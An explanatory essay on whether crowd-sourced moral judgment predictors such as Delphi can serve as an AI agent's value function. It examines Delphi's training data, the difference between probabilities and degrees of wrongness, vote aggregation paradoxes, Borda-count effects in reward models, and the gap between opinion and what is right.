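# Predicted Crowd Moral Judgment as a Value Function for AI

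## What it means to use predicted moral opinion as a value function

A moral judgment predictor is a machine-learning model that takes a short description of an action and outputs the verdict people would probably give, such as "wrong", "fine" or "good". Researchers gather many human verdicts on written cases and train a model to reproduce them, hoping it will also match people's verdicts on new cases. The best-known predictor is Delphi, which a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Delphi predicts opinion, which leaves open whether an AI agent could use such predictions as its goal, the quantity it tries to maximize when it decides what to do.

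Take a landlord who hands an AI agent the file of a tenant two months behind with the rent and asks it to sort the matter out. The agent drafts four plans: send a friendly reminder, propose a repayment schedule, telephone the tenant's employer, or change the locks while the tenant is at work. It writes each plan as a sentence and passes the sentences to a predictor, which returns a number for each, higher where people would be likelier to approve. Then it carries out the plan with the highest number. In symbols, the agent picks

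$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} V(d(a))$$

where $A$ is the set of plans, $d(a)$ is the sentence that describes plan $a$, and $V$ is the predictor's score. The $d$ is easy to overlook. The predictor receives only the sentence, and "changing the locks on a tenant" and "securing a property after missed payments" may be the same plan.

With four plans as familiar as these, the procedure would very likely pick a decent one. Any problems would arise when the plans are unfamiliar or when an agent compares a great many of them.

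$V$ is a value function in the sense that it scores actions or outcomes by how good they are, and designers build an agent to maximise that score. The term has a narrower meaning in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. There, a value function estimates the total reward the agent can expect from a given position onwards. It predicts a reward that somebody has already specified, whereas $V$ defines what counts as good.

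### Delphi and its training data

Delphi began as T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training). Earlier work had trained T5-11B further on commonsense questions to produce a model called UNICORN. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) produced Delphi by training UNICORN for about three days on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of moral verdicts. They started from a model with commonsense training because a sensible verdict on asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin depends on knowing what sockets do.

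The Norm Bank holds 1,670,620 items. Jiang and colleagues assembled it from five existing datasets: Social Chemistry, Moral Stories, Scruples, Social Bias Frames and ETHICS.

| Dataset | Items | A typical case | What fixes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1,449,134 | An everyday action, with or without its situation | The verdict inside a rule of thumb that a crowdworker wrote |
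| Moral Stories | 144,000 | An action within a short story | Whether a worker wrote the action to follow or to break a given norm |
| Scruples | 28,296 | Two actions side by side | Which of the two is more acceptable |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,242 | Posting a particular remark online | Whether the remark is offensive or lewd |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | A scenario of one or two sentences | A right-or-wrong verdict, on cases chosen to avoid dispute |

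Social Chemistry accounts for about 87% of the total, so most of what Delphi learned depends on how that dataset was built. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 104,000 one-line situations from two Reddit forums (one for confessions, one where people ask whether they behaved badly), a corpus of short stories and the Dear Abby advice column. For each situation, a crowdworker wrote one to five rules of thumb, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am", as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old. This produced 292,000 rules. A worker, probably a different one, then split each rule into an action and a judgment and placed the judgment on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Workers were told to record the rule's verdict rather than their own, but they could register disagreement in a separate estimate of how many people would share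 the judgment. Jiang and colleagues used the action as the case and the judgment, reduced to three classes, as the label.

So most labels in the Norm Bank don't come from a vote. The label on running the blender at 5am reflects one person's rule as another person interpreted it. Forbes and colleagues did put each of 400 rules to 50 workers, a subset that *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) later used on its own, but that is roughly one rule in 730. "Crowd judgment" ordinarily suggests many people's verdicts on the same case, whereas Delphi's training data mostly contain single verdicts on many different cases. Any pooling of opinion happens inside the model, as it learns patterns across those cases.

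The figure of 1.7 million also overstates the number of human decisions, because the same action can appear several times, as a statement and as a question, with and without its situation. Jiang and colleagues also made yes/no items by semi-automatically reversing rules ("it is rude to protect the feelings of others") and pairing them with a corrective answer ("no, it is kind").

Some of the verdicts are also not moral ones. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critical reply to Delphi, cites "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy", to which Delphi answered "it's bad", and treats this as medical advice that has strayed into a moral dataset. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), the later journal version of the Delphi work, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues defend a broad collection because moral psychologists have found no coherent line between moral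 norms and social conventions. That is a fair defence of including questions about running a blender at dawn, but a weaker one for soy milk, since an allergy is not a convention. Filtering was also possible, because Forbes and colleagues had workers tag each rule as morality, social norm, advice or plain fact.

The "people" whose moral judgments Delphi is said to predict are a narrow group. Of Social Chemistry's 137 workers, 89% identified as white and 94% had spent ten or more years in the United States. Of the Moral Stories workers, 98.5% lived there. The ETHICS and Scruples papers don't report such figures.

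For a described action, Delphi returns a class label (positive, discretionary or negative, where discretionary means a matter of personal choice) and a short phrase. "Killing a bear" gets "it's wrong", "killing a bear to save a child" gets "it's okay", and "killing a bear to please a child" gets "it's wrong". For a statement, it returns agreement or disagreement and a phrase, such as "no, women can" in response to "women cannot be scientists". It can also compare two actions, though Jiang and colleagues do not regard that as its intended use. Delphi matched the annotators' label on 92.8% of Norm Bank items held back from training, but it also made some bizarre errors.

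### Describing, advising, vetoing, deciding

A model like this can do several quite different jobs, and an objection to one of them may not touch the others.

The model's output can be read as a description of opinion. "It's wrong" then means "people like the annotators would call this wrong", a descriptive claim that is true or false in the way a survey result is. The normative claim that the action is wrong does not follow from it. Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi with the World Values Survey, which has collected moral views from many countries since 1981 without endorsing any of them.

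A system that predicts moral opinion can be used to advise people. Visitors to the Delphi website sent it more than four million queries. Many of them must have read the replies as moral pronouncements, because the site added a disclaimer within days and soon afterwards three checkboxes that users had to tick, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. The practice has since spread to general-purpose chatbots, and *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) observes that people increasingly consult language models for moral judgment. A person who receives advice still decides whether to act on it, and can ignore odd verdicts such as those in Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us*, that becoming a robot is "bad" but becoming a cyborg is "acceptable".

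The predictor can act as a veto on an agent that has some other goal, blocking or discouraging the options it marks as bad. GALAD, the game-playing agent in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022), works roughly this way. Its formal set-up has separate functions for game reward and social value, and the agent learns from a model of commonsense morality to propose fewer harmful actions. A veto is a relatively easy job for the predictor, which has to catch the bad options but does not have to rank the acceptable ones, because the game's reward does that.

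Predicted moral opinion can also be the agent's only objective, as with the landlord's agent. The predictor then has to rank every option, including the harmless ones, and the agent has no second goal that could lead it to reject a plan the predictor mistakenly scores highly.

Jiang and colleagues have run a small version of this last arrangement. They tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, to write five-sentence stories, then gave it an opening sentence and had it propose five continuations. Delphi scored the story so far with each continuation attached. The researchers subtracted the "negative" score from the "positive" score, kept the continuation with the highest result (choosing at random if several passed 0.999), and repeated the process until the story was complete. Across 100 stories, human raters found more care, fairness and loyalty in the characters than with any alternative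 method. The margins over the strongest alternative on each measure ranged from 12.1% to 30.5%, and the prose was about as good.

Some of that gain is probably not moral. In one sample story, a darts player named Craig loses all his matches and quits under ordinary text generation, but wins the tournament and practises every day under Delphi's scoring. Losing at darts wrongs nobody, yet one of the measures, the impact on the characters, explicitly counted winning a prize as a plus. A preference for happy endings does not explain the whole gain, though, because a scorer that rewarded only positive sentiment did clearly worse on care (39.3 against Delphi's 51.3).

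### What Delphi's makers claim

Jiang and colleagues base Delphi's design on a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls for finding patterns in people's moral judgments, but they say repeatedly that they aim only to describe opinion. Treating the dominant opinion as binding, they write, "requires additional arguments", which they do not offer. They reject any use of Delphi as a moral authority or a source of ethical advice for humans, and they repeat in the 2025 article that it "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide".

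These disclaimers mostly concern people who might take Delphi's advice. The team is more open about what other machines might do with its output. They think humans should decide whether and how automated systems apply such a model, and they list as an open question how a system like Delphi could shape other models, for instance "by influencing the objective function". Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) come closest to the proposal in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, which introduced the ETHICS dataset. They suggest that predicting moral judgments might help to steer chatbots and eventually to "regularize open-ended reinforcement learning agents". Regularising an agent means adding a term to its objective that constrains it, whereas the value-function proposal makes predicted approval the whole objective. The proposal therefore goes beyond what either team claims, and refuting it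 would not refute Delphi as a model of what its annotators think.

### The proposal as a chain of premises

Spelled out, the case for handing the landlord's agent a predictor and telling it to maximise needs four things to be true.

1. The score has the form a value function needs.
2. Crowd judgment tracks what is right.
3. The prediction tracks crowd judgment.
4. Both of those links hold when an agent searches for high scores.

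The premise about form can fail even if every verdict is correct. Suppose the agent must choose between a plan that will certainly embarrass the tenant and one with a one-in-a-hundred chance of leaving the tenant homeless. The right choice depends on how much worse homelessness is than embarrassment. A classifier that labels both outcomes "negative" does not provide that information, and the numbers behind the label may not either.

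Moving from a descriptive claim to a normative one requires a premise about what is right, and Jiang and colleagues say this step needs further argument. Machine learning cannot supply that premise. A predictor that matched its annotators perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

The 92.8% figure is evidence only about whether the prediction tracks crowd judgment, which is an empirical question. It also covers only cases like those in the training data, which are everyday situations described in a sentence or so of English.

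Using the predicted judgment $V$ to search over plans requires a separate premise, because the plan an agent chooses is not a typical plan. Write $C(a)$ for the crowd's judgment of a plan and $R(a)$ for how right the plan actually is. A test on randomly drawn cases can show that $V$ is close to $C$ on average, and a philosopher might argue that $C$ is close to $R$ on average. But the agent acts on $a^*$, which it selected because $V$ was high there. $V$ can be high because the plan is good, or because the predictor or the crowd overrates it. If such errors are rare, an agent that compares five plans will seldom encounter one, but an agent that compares a million may encounter many and will tend to choose the overrated plans.

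None of the premises has to hold exactly. Little harm results if the agent proposes a repayment schedule when a friendly reminder would have been slightly better. But predicted moral opinion is a much worse value function if errors that are rare among ordinary plans are common among the plans it ranks highest.

People who live under a standard ordinarily expect to be able to challenge it and sometimes to get it changed. Accurate verdicts alone don't meet this expectation. Suppose all four premises hold and the agent correctly does something that seriously harms the tenant. If the tenant asks why, the true answer is that this plan scored 0.97 and the next one 0.95. That answer contains no reasoning that the tenant could examine or dispute, and it doesn't identify anyone with the authority to reconsider the decision. Jiang and colleagues leave for future research whether explanations could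 make such a model's decisions traceable and accountable.

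## What the score measures: votes, probabilities and degrees of wrongness

The landlord's agent compares four plans once and carries out the best of them, so the score only has to put the plans in a sensible order. An agent that faces uncertain outcomes, or acts thousands of times in a row, needs more than that from a value function:

- A consistent ranking. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A has to rank above C, and verdicts on connected questions must not contradict each other.
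- Magnitudes, meaning how much worse one outcome is than another.
- Trade-offs under risk. The usual method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, which only makes sense if the values are magnitudes.
- A rule for adding up over time, so that the agent can compare one long course of action with another.

Delphi and similar classifiers output a probability for each class, such as 0.98 for "wrong". An agent can rank plans by these probabilities, but the ranking will reflect how many people would object to each plan. A probability alone does not measure how wrong a plan is.

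### A probability is not a degree of wrongness

The meaning of that 0.98 follows from how a classifier learns. Suppose a share $q$ of annotators would call an act wrong, and the model gives "wrong" the probability $p$. The average penalty in training is

$$L(p) = -q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $p=q$. So a perfectly trained model outputs the share of people who would call the act wrong. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, describe the same ceiling for Delphi: a good model could at best match a poll of the population whose judgments it learned from.

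A poll measures how many people call an act wrong, not how wrong they think it is. If 98% of people call it wrong to take a neighbour's newspaper, and 70% call it wrong for a doctor to give a dying patient a fatal dose at the patient's request, an agent that minimises P(wrong) treats taking the newspaper as the worse act. If it has to do one or the other, it gives the fatal dose. Yet many of the 70% would regard the dose as a killing, while few of the 98% would be much troubled by the missing newspaper. Nearly everyone condemns murder too, so murder and petty theft both score near the top of the scale, and a gap of a hundredth or so has to represent the whole moral difference between them. Jiang and colleagues seem to have expected similar crowding at the good end, since their story generator chose at random among continuations that scored above 0.999.

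Agreement might still be a rough guide to severity if people waver more over minor wrongs than over serious ones. Statistical models in the tradition of the psychologist Louis Thurstone formalize this idea by assuming that each person perceives an act's wrongness as an average $\mu$ plus random variation with spread $\sigma$, and calls the act wrong if the result is above zero. Then $P(\text{wrong})=\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\sigma$ is 1 for every act, the newspaper has a $\mu$ of about 2.05 and the fatal dose about 0.52. But if opinions about the dose are spread ten times as widely, its $\mu$ is 5.2 and it ranks as worse than the newspaper. Opinions spread widely on contested acts, so converting agreement to severity is least reliable for them.

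Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, criticise a real scheme for making this mistake. Its designers asked 289 online workers to choose between eight types of kidney patient and turned the choices into weights. When several sets of transplants would treat the same number of patients, the scheme picked the set with the highest total weight. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, the scheme gives the young patient nine times the weight. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that a preference of 0.9 doesn't mean that treating the young patient is nine times as valuable.

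A score like 0.70 is also ambiguous. Most cases in Delphi's training data have only one person's verdict, so the model may output 0.70 because people split 70 to 30 or because it can't determine what the sentence describes. A sensible agent would treat these situations differently, perhaps by avoiding a divisive act in the first and asking for more detail in the second.

The ceiling on probabilities does the most damage once outcomes are uncertain. Return to the choice between certain embarrassment for the tenant and a one-in-a-hundred chance of homelessness. Let P(wrong) be 0.90 for the embarrassment, 0.99 for the homelessness and 0.05 if nothing bad happens. The certain embarrassment then scores 0.90, and the gamble scores

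$$0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.99 \times 0.05 \approx 0.06$$

so the agent gambles. That may be the right choice if homelessness is fifty times as bad as embarrassment, and the wrong one if it is two hundred times as bad. But the agent would gamble in either case. To make it prefer the embarrassment, homelessness would need a score above 85, on a scale that ends at 1.

The agent could avoid this arithmetic by submitting the gamble itself ("taking a 1% chance of making a tenant homeless") to the predictor, so that the crowd's predicted judgment already accounts for the risk. This would work only if people had stable opinions about a 1% chance as opposed to a 0.1% chance, and a predictor is unlikely to learn them well from a collection of one-line everyday situations.

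### Adding up verdicts

Reinforcement learning agents normally maximise a sum of rewards, one for each step. Suppose that the reward is Delphi's "positive" score minus its "negative" score, the quantity that Jiang and colleagues used to choose story continuations. Holding a door open might score 0.95, and poisoning a village well −0.99. An agent that poisons the well and then holds two doors open totals 0.91, slightly less than the 0.95 it would get for holding one door and poisoning nobody. If it poisons the well and holds 200 doors, it totals about 189, compared with 95 for holding 100 doors and poisoning nobody. An agent maximising this total would therefore poison a well whenever doing so gave it time to hold two more doors open.

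Dropping the credit for good deeds doesn't solve the problem. If the agent minimizes the sum of P(wrong) alone, two stolen newspapers (1.96) count as worse than one poisoned well (0.99). Fifty harmless acts at 0.02 each add up to about as much as the well, which gives the agent a reason to do as little as possible. The total also depends on how actions are divided into steps, because a phone call to the tenant's employer can be recorded as one step or as ten.

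Many agents also discount future rewards, multiplying each one by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, an atrocity 500 steps away counts for less than 1% as much as one committed now. Discounting is standard in mathematics, but using it as a moral rule needs a justification that verdicts on single acts could not provide, however many were collected.

Scoring a course of action by its worst step would stop kindnesses from cancelling atrocities, but later wrongs would not change the score unless they were worse than that step. The predictor could instead score the whole history at once. The story generator did this, which is feasible for five-sentence stories. An agent that had performed thousands of acts would have to summarize them, and the score would depend on what the summary left out.

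### Majorities that contradict each other

Pooling many people's verdicts can produce inconsistent results even when each person is consistent. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) illustrates this with a court case devised by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain action and the defendant did it.

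| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly, yet the majority holds that both conditions for liability are met and that the defendant is not liable. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A predictor that had learned the three majority verdicts perfectly would reproduce the contradiction. An agent that asked it about liability directly would conclude that the defendant is not liable, but an agent that asked about the two conditions and drew the conclusion itself would conclude that the defendant is.

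The problem can also arise outside courts and contracts. List reports that majority views can contradict each other whenever the questions include three or more statements that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one were left out. Moral questions readily take this form: "breaking a promise to a tenant is always wrong", "this plan breaks a promise to a tenant", "this plan is not wrong". Each statement could win a majority even if no one accepts all three.

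Comparisons between options can go wrong in a related way, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. If one voter ranks three plans A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent that gives each plan its own number avoids this cycle in its own rankings, but its scores don't show that the cycle exists among the voters, and a majority will disagree with part of any order it produces.

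Changing the voting rule offers limited help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* sets out an impossibility theorem by Franz Dietrich and List for sufficiently rich sets of connected questions. The theorem shows that only dictatorships, which copy one person's views regardless of everyone else's, can meet four conditions together. The rule must accept any combination of consistent individual views, always return a complete and consistent set of verdicts, respect unanimity, and settle each question only by what people think about that question.

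A predictor that scores one sentence at a time nearly meets the last of these conditions. It doesn't fully meet it because what a neural network learns from one case affects its output on others. Training may remove some contradictions, but it isn't guaranteed to. The obvious way to avoid them is to give up that last condition, for instance by voting on the premises and deducing the conclusion. Somebody then has to decide which questions count as premises, and in the court case that decision determines who wins.

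### The Moral Machine and its voters

The largest attempt to base machine decisions on a crowd's moral preferences began with a website, described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). The site showed visitors what would happen if a self-driving car with failed brakes swerved or stayed on course, and they clicked on the outcome they preferred, 13 times in a session. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of lives, the age, sex and social status of the people, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The site gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

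The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues report each effect as a difference in probability. Young characters, for example, had a probability of being spared that was 0.49 higher than that of old ones. This measures how reliably age sways people's choices, and it would be the same kidney-exchange mistake to read it as the amount by which a young life is worth more. Nor do Awad and colleagues treat the results as instructions. They note that official German guidelines from 2017 prohibit distinctions by age, and that policymakers need not follow the public on this. (Whether a majority is any guide to what is right is a separate matter.)

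Noothigattu and colleagues did turn the data into a decision procedure, using an earlier set of 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people. It has four steps:

1. Collect each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model of each voter. An outcome is a list $x$ of 23 features, such as how many girls or male athletes die, and the voter has a list $\beta$ of 23 weights. The model assumes that the voter tends to prefer outcomes with a higher value of $\beta \cdot x$, with some random noise.
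3. Average all the voters' weights into a single list $\bar\beta$.
4. In an emergency, choose the available outcome with the highest $\bar\beta \cdot x$.

They intend the last step only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the accident has failed and the law does not settle the matter. They also prove that, under their noise assumptions, all the common voting rules would accept the outcome this step picks. But the proof concerns the averaged model, in which a single list of weights replaces the whole population and removes opposing camps before the vote. It therefore does not resolve the disputes over which voting rule to use when people are divided.

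The average is an accurate summary of the individual models. In 3,000 test dilemmas, it picked the same winner as an election among the modelled voters 98.2% of the time with two options, and 95.1% with ten. How well the models match the actual voters is less clear. The data contain about 14 choices per person, fewer than the 23 weights to be estimated, and Noothigattu and colleagues accept that this may be too few. The scenarios also include no probabilities or degrees of harm, a limitation they list and one that matters more for a value function. Everybody in the car's path dies, so the data can't show how people would weigh a broken leg against a small risk of death.

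Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what the averaging step does to minorities. They imagine two groups whose members agree among themselves, treat each group's weights as an arrow of length 1, and count how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. One might expect a minority of 30% to win 30% of the disputes. It wins fewer. If $\alpha$ is the minority's share of the population and $\varphi$ the angle between the two arrows, the average lies at an angle $\psi$ from the majority's arrow, where

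$$\tan\psi = \frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\varphi}$$

and the minority wins a fraction $\psi/\varphi$ of the disputes. For a 30% minority that comes to about 26% when the arrows are at right angles, and to about one in eight when the angle is 150 degrees. The further apart the groups are, the less the minority gets.

The minority fares worse if people misreport their views to pull the average their way. The majority can always cancel the minority's influence by exaggerating in the opposite direction, and Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever people's reports reach a stable state (a pure-strategy equilibrium), the majority wins every dispute. Honest reporting may be a fair assumption for crowdworkers who don't know what their labels are for, but it would be a poor one for a public that knew the labels would govern its cars.

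The alternatives they discuss also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in their two-group setting, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and using that person's weights gives minorities their proportional share, but it leaves a serious decision to chance. Averaging isn't especially harsh on minorities by comparison, and a predictor that learns only the most common verdict on each case gives the minority no influence.

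### Comparisons and the Borda count

Asking people to compare acts seems like a good way to fix the newspaper problem. Most people would presumably say that killing someone is worse than stealing a newspaper, regardless of how many would call each act wrong. Developers also usually use comparisons to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of replies. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

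The standard reward model assumes that everybody shares one scale of value $u$ and prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $e^{u(a)}/(e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)})$. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what the method learns when people differ in ways the data doesn't record, which they call hidden context. They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair of options equally likely to be compared, the learned scores rank the options by Borda count, an old voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it wins against the other options. Equivalently, with five options, each voter gives four points to their favourite, three to the next, and so on down to zero.

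Noothigattu and colleagues give a small election that exposes a weakness of this rule. In the landlord's terms, two equally large groups of annotators rank five plans:

| Plan | Place in group 1 | Place in group 2 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly reminder | 1st | 3rd | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Curt reminder | 2nd | 4th | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Curt reminder at midnight | 3rd | 5th | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Repayment schedule | 4th | 1st | 1 + 4 = 5 |
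| Repayment schedule with a late fee | 5th | 2nd | 0 + 3 = 3 |

The friendly reminder wins. If we remove the two curt reminders, which everyone ranks below the friendly one, the friendly reminder gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, the repayment schedule 1 + 2 = 3, and the schedule with a fee 0 + 1 = 1. The repayment schedule now wins, although nobody has changed their mind. A reward model's scores therefore depend on which options the developers happened to include in the training comparisons. A dataset with many inferior versions of one plan will inflate that plan's score.

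Borda count also barely reflects how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American scholarship for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, it is worth 1.2 units per user on average. But it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. More data would not help, because the comparisons would be the same if the low-income students gained only 2 units and the average were −0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value.

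Despite the theorem, comparisons do recover that ranking when the hidden differences amount to random noise that is much the same for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving full weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, since it favours whoever has the most extreme preferences. Delphi learned mostly from verdicts on single acts, so its scores are closer to vote shares than to Borda counts. A team that switched to comparisons to fix the newspaper problem would get a better ordering of petty and serious wrongs, but still no measure of how wrong each one is.

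### Severity ratings and distributions of opinion

The direct way to get magnitudes is to ask people how wrong each act is. Delphi's developers had a little of this information and discarded it when they reduced Social Chemistry's five-step scale to three classes. The five steps would have separated the newspaper from a killing, but not a killing from a massacre, because both belong on the bottom step, "very bad".

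People may also use such scales differently. Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with moral labels, grades the severity of acts from 1 to 3, and Sagar, in *Patronus*, leaves the grades out because earlier work found them inconsistent between annotators. Sagar's replacement is to have a language model mark each event on five dimensions taken from moral psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. On each dimension an event can count as a virtue, a vice or neither, and the game-playing agent subtracts a penalty proportional to

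$$\sum_i w_i\,(\text{vice}_i - \text{virtue}_i)$$

where the weights $w_i$ express how much each dimension matters. This captures what kind of wrong an act is, which a single score can't. It doesn't capture how bad the act is, since harming one person and harming a hundred both count as one vice. Virtues can also cancel vices within a single act. With equal weights, hurting a stranger out of loyalty to a friend incurs no penalty at all. And the designer still has to find the weights somewhere. Sagar takes some of them from the average questionnaire answers of American liberals, moderates and conservatives, so the choice of crowd returns in another form.

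Decision theory offers a stricter way to measure magnitudes, by asking people about gambles. Someone who is indifferent between certain embarrassment and a one-in-a-hundred chance of homelessness (and otherwise no harm) has in effect rated homelessness a hundred times worse. This method gives an agent the trade-offs it needs, but only on one person's scale. Combining two people's answers requires deciding what counts as equally bad for both.

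A model can also predict the whole spread of opinion instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that output a distribution of values for each reply. They tested them on a public dataset in which some annotators had judged which reply was more helpful and others which was more harmless. The models had no information about which criterion each annotator had used. They still attributed a larger share of the variation to hidden context on the combined data than on either half alone, so they had detected the disagreement without a label for it.

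The team then checked how often a reward model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots. An ordinary reward model did so 25.1% of the time. The two distributional models did slightly worse, at 30.5% and 32.1%, when each reply was scored by the average of its distribution. When the researchers used the bottom 1% of the distribution instead, the rates fell to 20.3% and 13.4%, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary requests. So the improvement came from a cautious rule for using the distribution, which the researchers chose rather than learned from the data.

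That choice would matter a lot for moral verdicts. Suppose people rate wrongness from 0 to 100 and a model predicts their ratings perfectly. Everyone gives the stolen newspaper a 2. Serving beef at a wedding gets 0 from 95% of people and 90 from the other 5%, who think killing animals for food is gravely wrong. The beef is worse by the average rating (4.5 against 2), but the newspaper is worse by the median (2 against 0). If the score comes from the sternest 1% of raters, serving beef is among the worst things the agent could do. Each rule gives a small group with a strong objection a different amount of power, and the ratings don't show how much it should have.

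## Whether majority opinion is evidence of what is right

Even if the developers of a predictor solved all of these problems with the score, the landlord's agent would have only accurate predictions of how many people would object to each plan and how strongly, and an agreed rule for combining their views. To treat what people think of a plan as a measure of how good it is, the designers need the second premise, that crowd judgment tracks what is right.

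### From "is" to "ought"

In 1740 the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality kept moving from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be, without explaining the step. A similar argument applies to predictors:

1. At best, a moral judgment predictor reports what people think is right.
2. A report of what people think does not by itself imply that anything is right.
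3. An agent that maximises the predictor's score treats the highest-scoring plan as the one it ought to carry out.
4. So the agent's design depends on a further moral premise, which connects what people think with what is right.

The further premise could still be true, but somebody has to defend it on moral grounds, because more data about opinion would only make the report in step 1 more accurate.

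In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) use this argument against deriving an AI's values from observations of people. One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was soon repeating their racist remarks. The fact that people talk this way is no reason to think anyone should. Kim and colleagues consider adding the premise that "machines ought to have our values no matter what". The inference then works, but one can still ask what justifies the new premise, and answering with another fact about people leaves the same gap. They also don't think observing better people would help, because unconscious prejudice affects the decisions of people who sincerely reject it, and professional ethicists' intuitions are about as vulnerable to bias as anyone else's.

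Kim and colleagues would rather start from moral principles. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, had already contrasted systems that copy human values with systems anchored in principles, and the 2021 proposal combines principles with observation. Designers choose a principle they can defend by argument, derive a factual test from it for each plan, and use machine learning to estimate whether the plan passes. Suppose the landlord's agent considers getting the keys back by falsely promising the tenant more time. Under one such principle, the test is whether false promises of this kind would still work if every landlord in the same position made them. That depends on what tenants would believe, so survey data could help answer the question. Opinion would then be evidence about facts, not the source of the principle. But Kim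 and colleagues don't defend their particular principles in detail, and moral philosophers disagree about them, so a designer who adopts them is also making a contestable moral choice.

Talat and colleagues argue that Delphi was always normative, whatever its makers call it, because moral judgments are by nature prescriptions. As evidence, they cite Jiang and colleagues' description of the training data as a "moral textbook" for machines, which a purely descriptive model would not need. They add that disagreement among annotators is welcome in a survey, which can report both sides, but not in a system that has to return one verdict.

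This seems too strong as a claim about every use of such a model. A historian can report that most Romans accepted slavery without endorsing it, and someone can read Delphi's output as a survey result in the same way. But how people read the output makes no difference to an agent that maximises the score. The agent carries out whichever plan scores highest, so its designers have in effect prescribed that plan. Talat and colleagues are therefore right about using the model as a value function, even if they are wrong about reading its output as a survey result.

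Several Moral Machine researchers have already taken this step from description to prescription by building a voting system from the project's survey data. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, call that system plainly normative and treat the survey data as at most a proxy for what a car ought to do.

### Whether a majority can make something right

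The missing premise has two versions, which critics often confuse. In the first, an action is right *because* most people judge it right, so a poll would settle a moral question as a vote count settles an election. In the second, the majority's judgment is a *sign* that the action is right, so a poll would usually indicate the right answer but could be wrong.

Whether majority opinion can make something right depends on what moral claims are about. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. On this view, if sex discrimination is wrong, it is wrong even in a society where everybody approves of it. If realism is true, a majority can't make something right by approving of it, but its opinion could still be evidence of what is right.

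Cultural relativism seems to give majority opinion more weight. On this view, an action is right or wrong only relative to a community's norms, so facts about a community's opinions could settle moral questions within it. The designer then has to decide which community counts. The landlord and the tenant may come from different communities, and each belongs to several, such as a country, a religion and a generation. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage that *A Word on Machine Ethics* quotes, that their data mainly reflect English-speaking cultures of the United States, so a relativist would see no reason to apply Delphi's verdicts to a flat in Lagos. Relativism can't settle which community counts, because any rule for choosing one, such as "use the norms of the place where the agent acts", is itself a moral rule that some communities accept and others reject.

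A majority's verdict on a case can differ from the norms of its own community. Most people in a town might excuse a popular landlord for a lockout that their norms forbid. A relativist could say they were mistaken.

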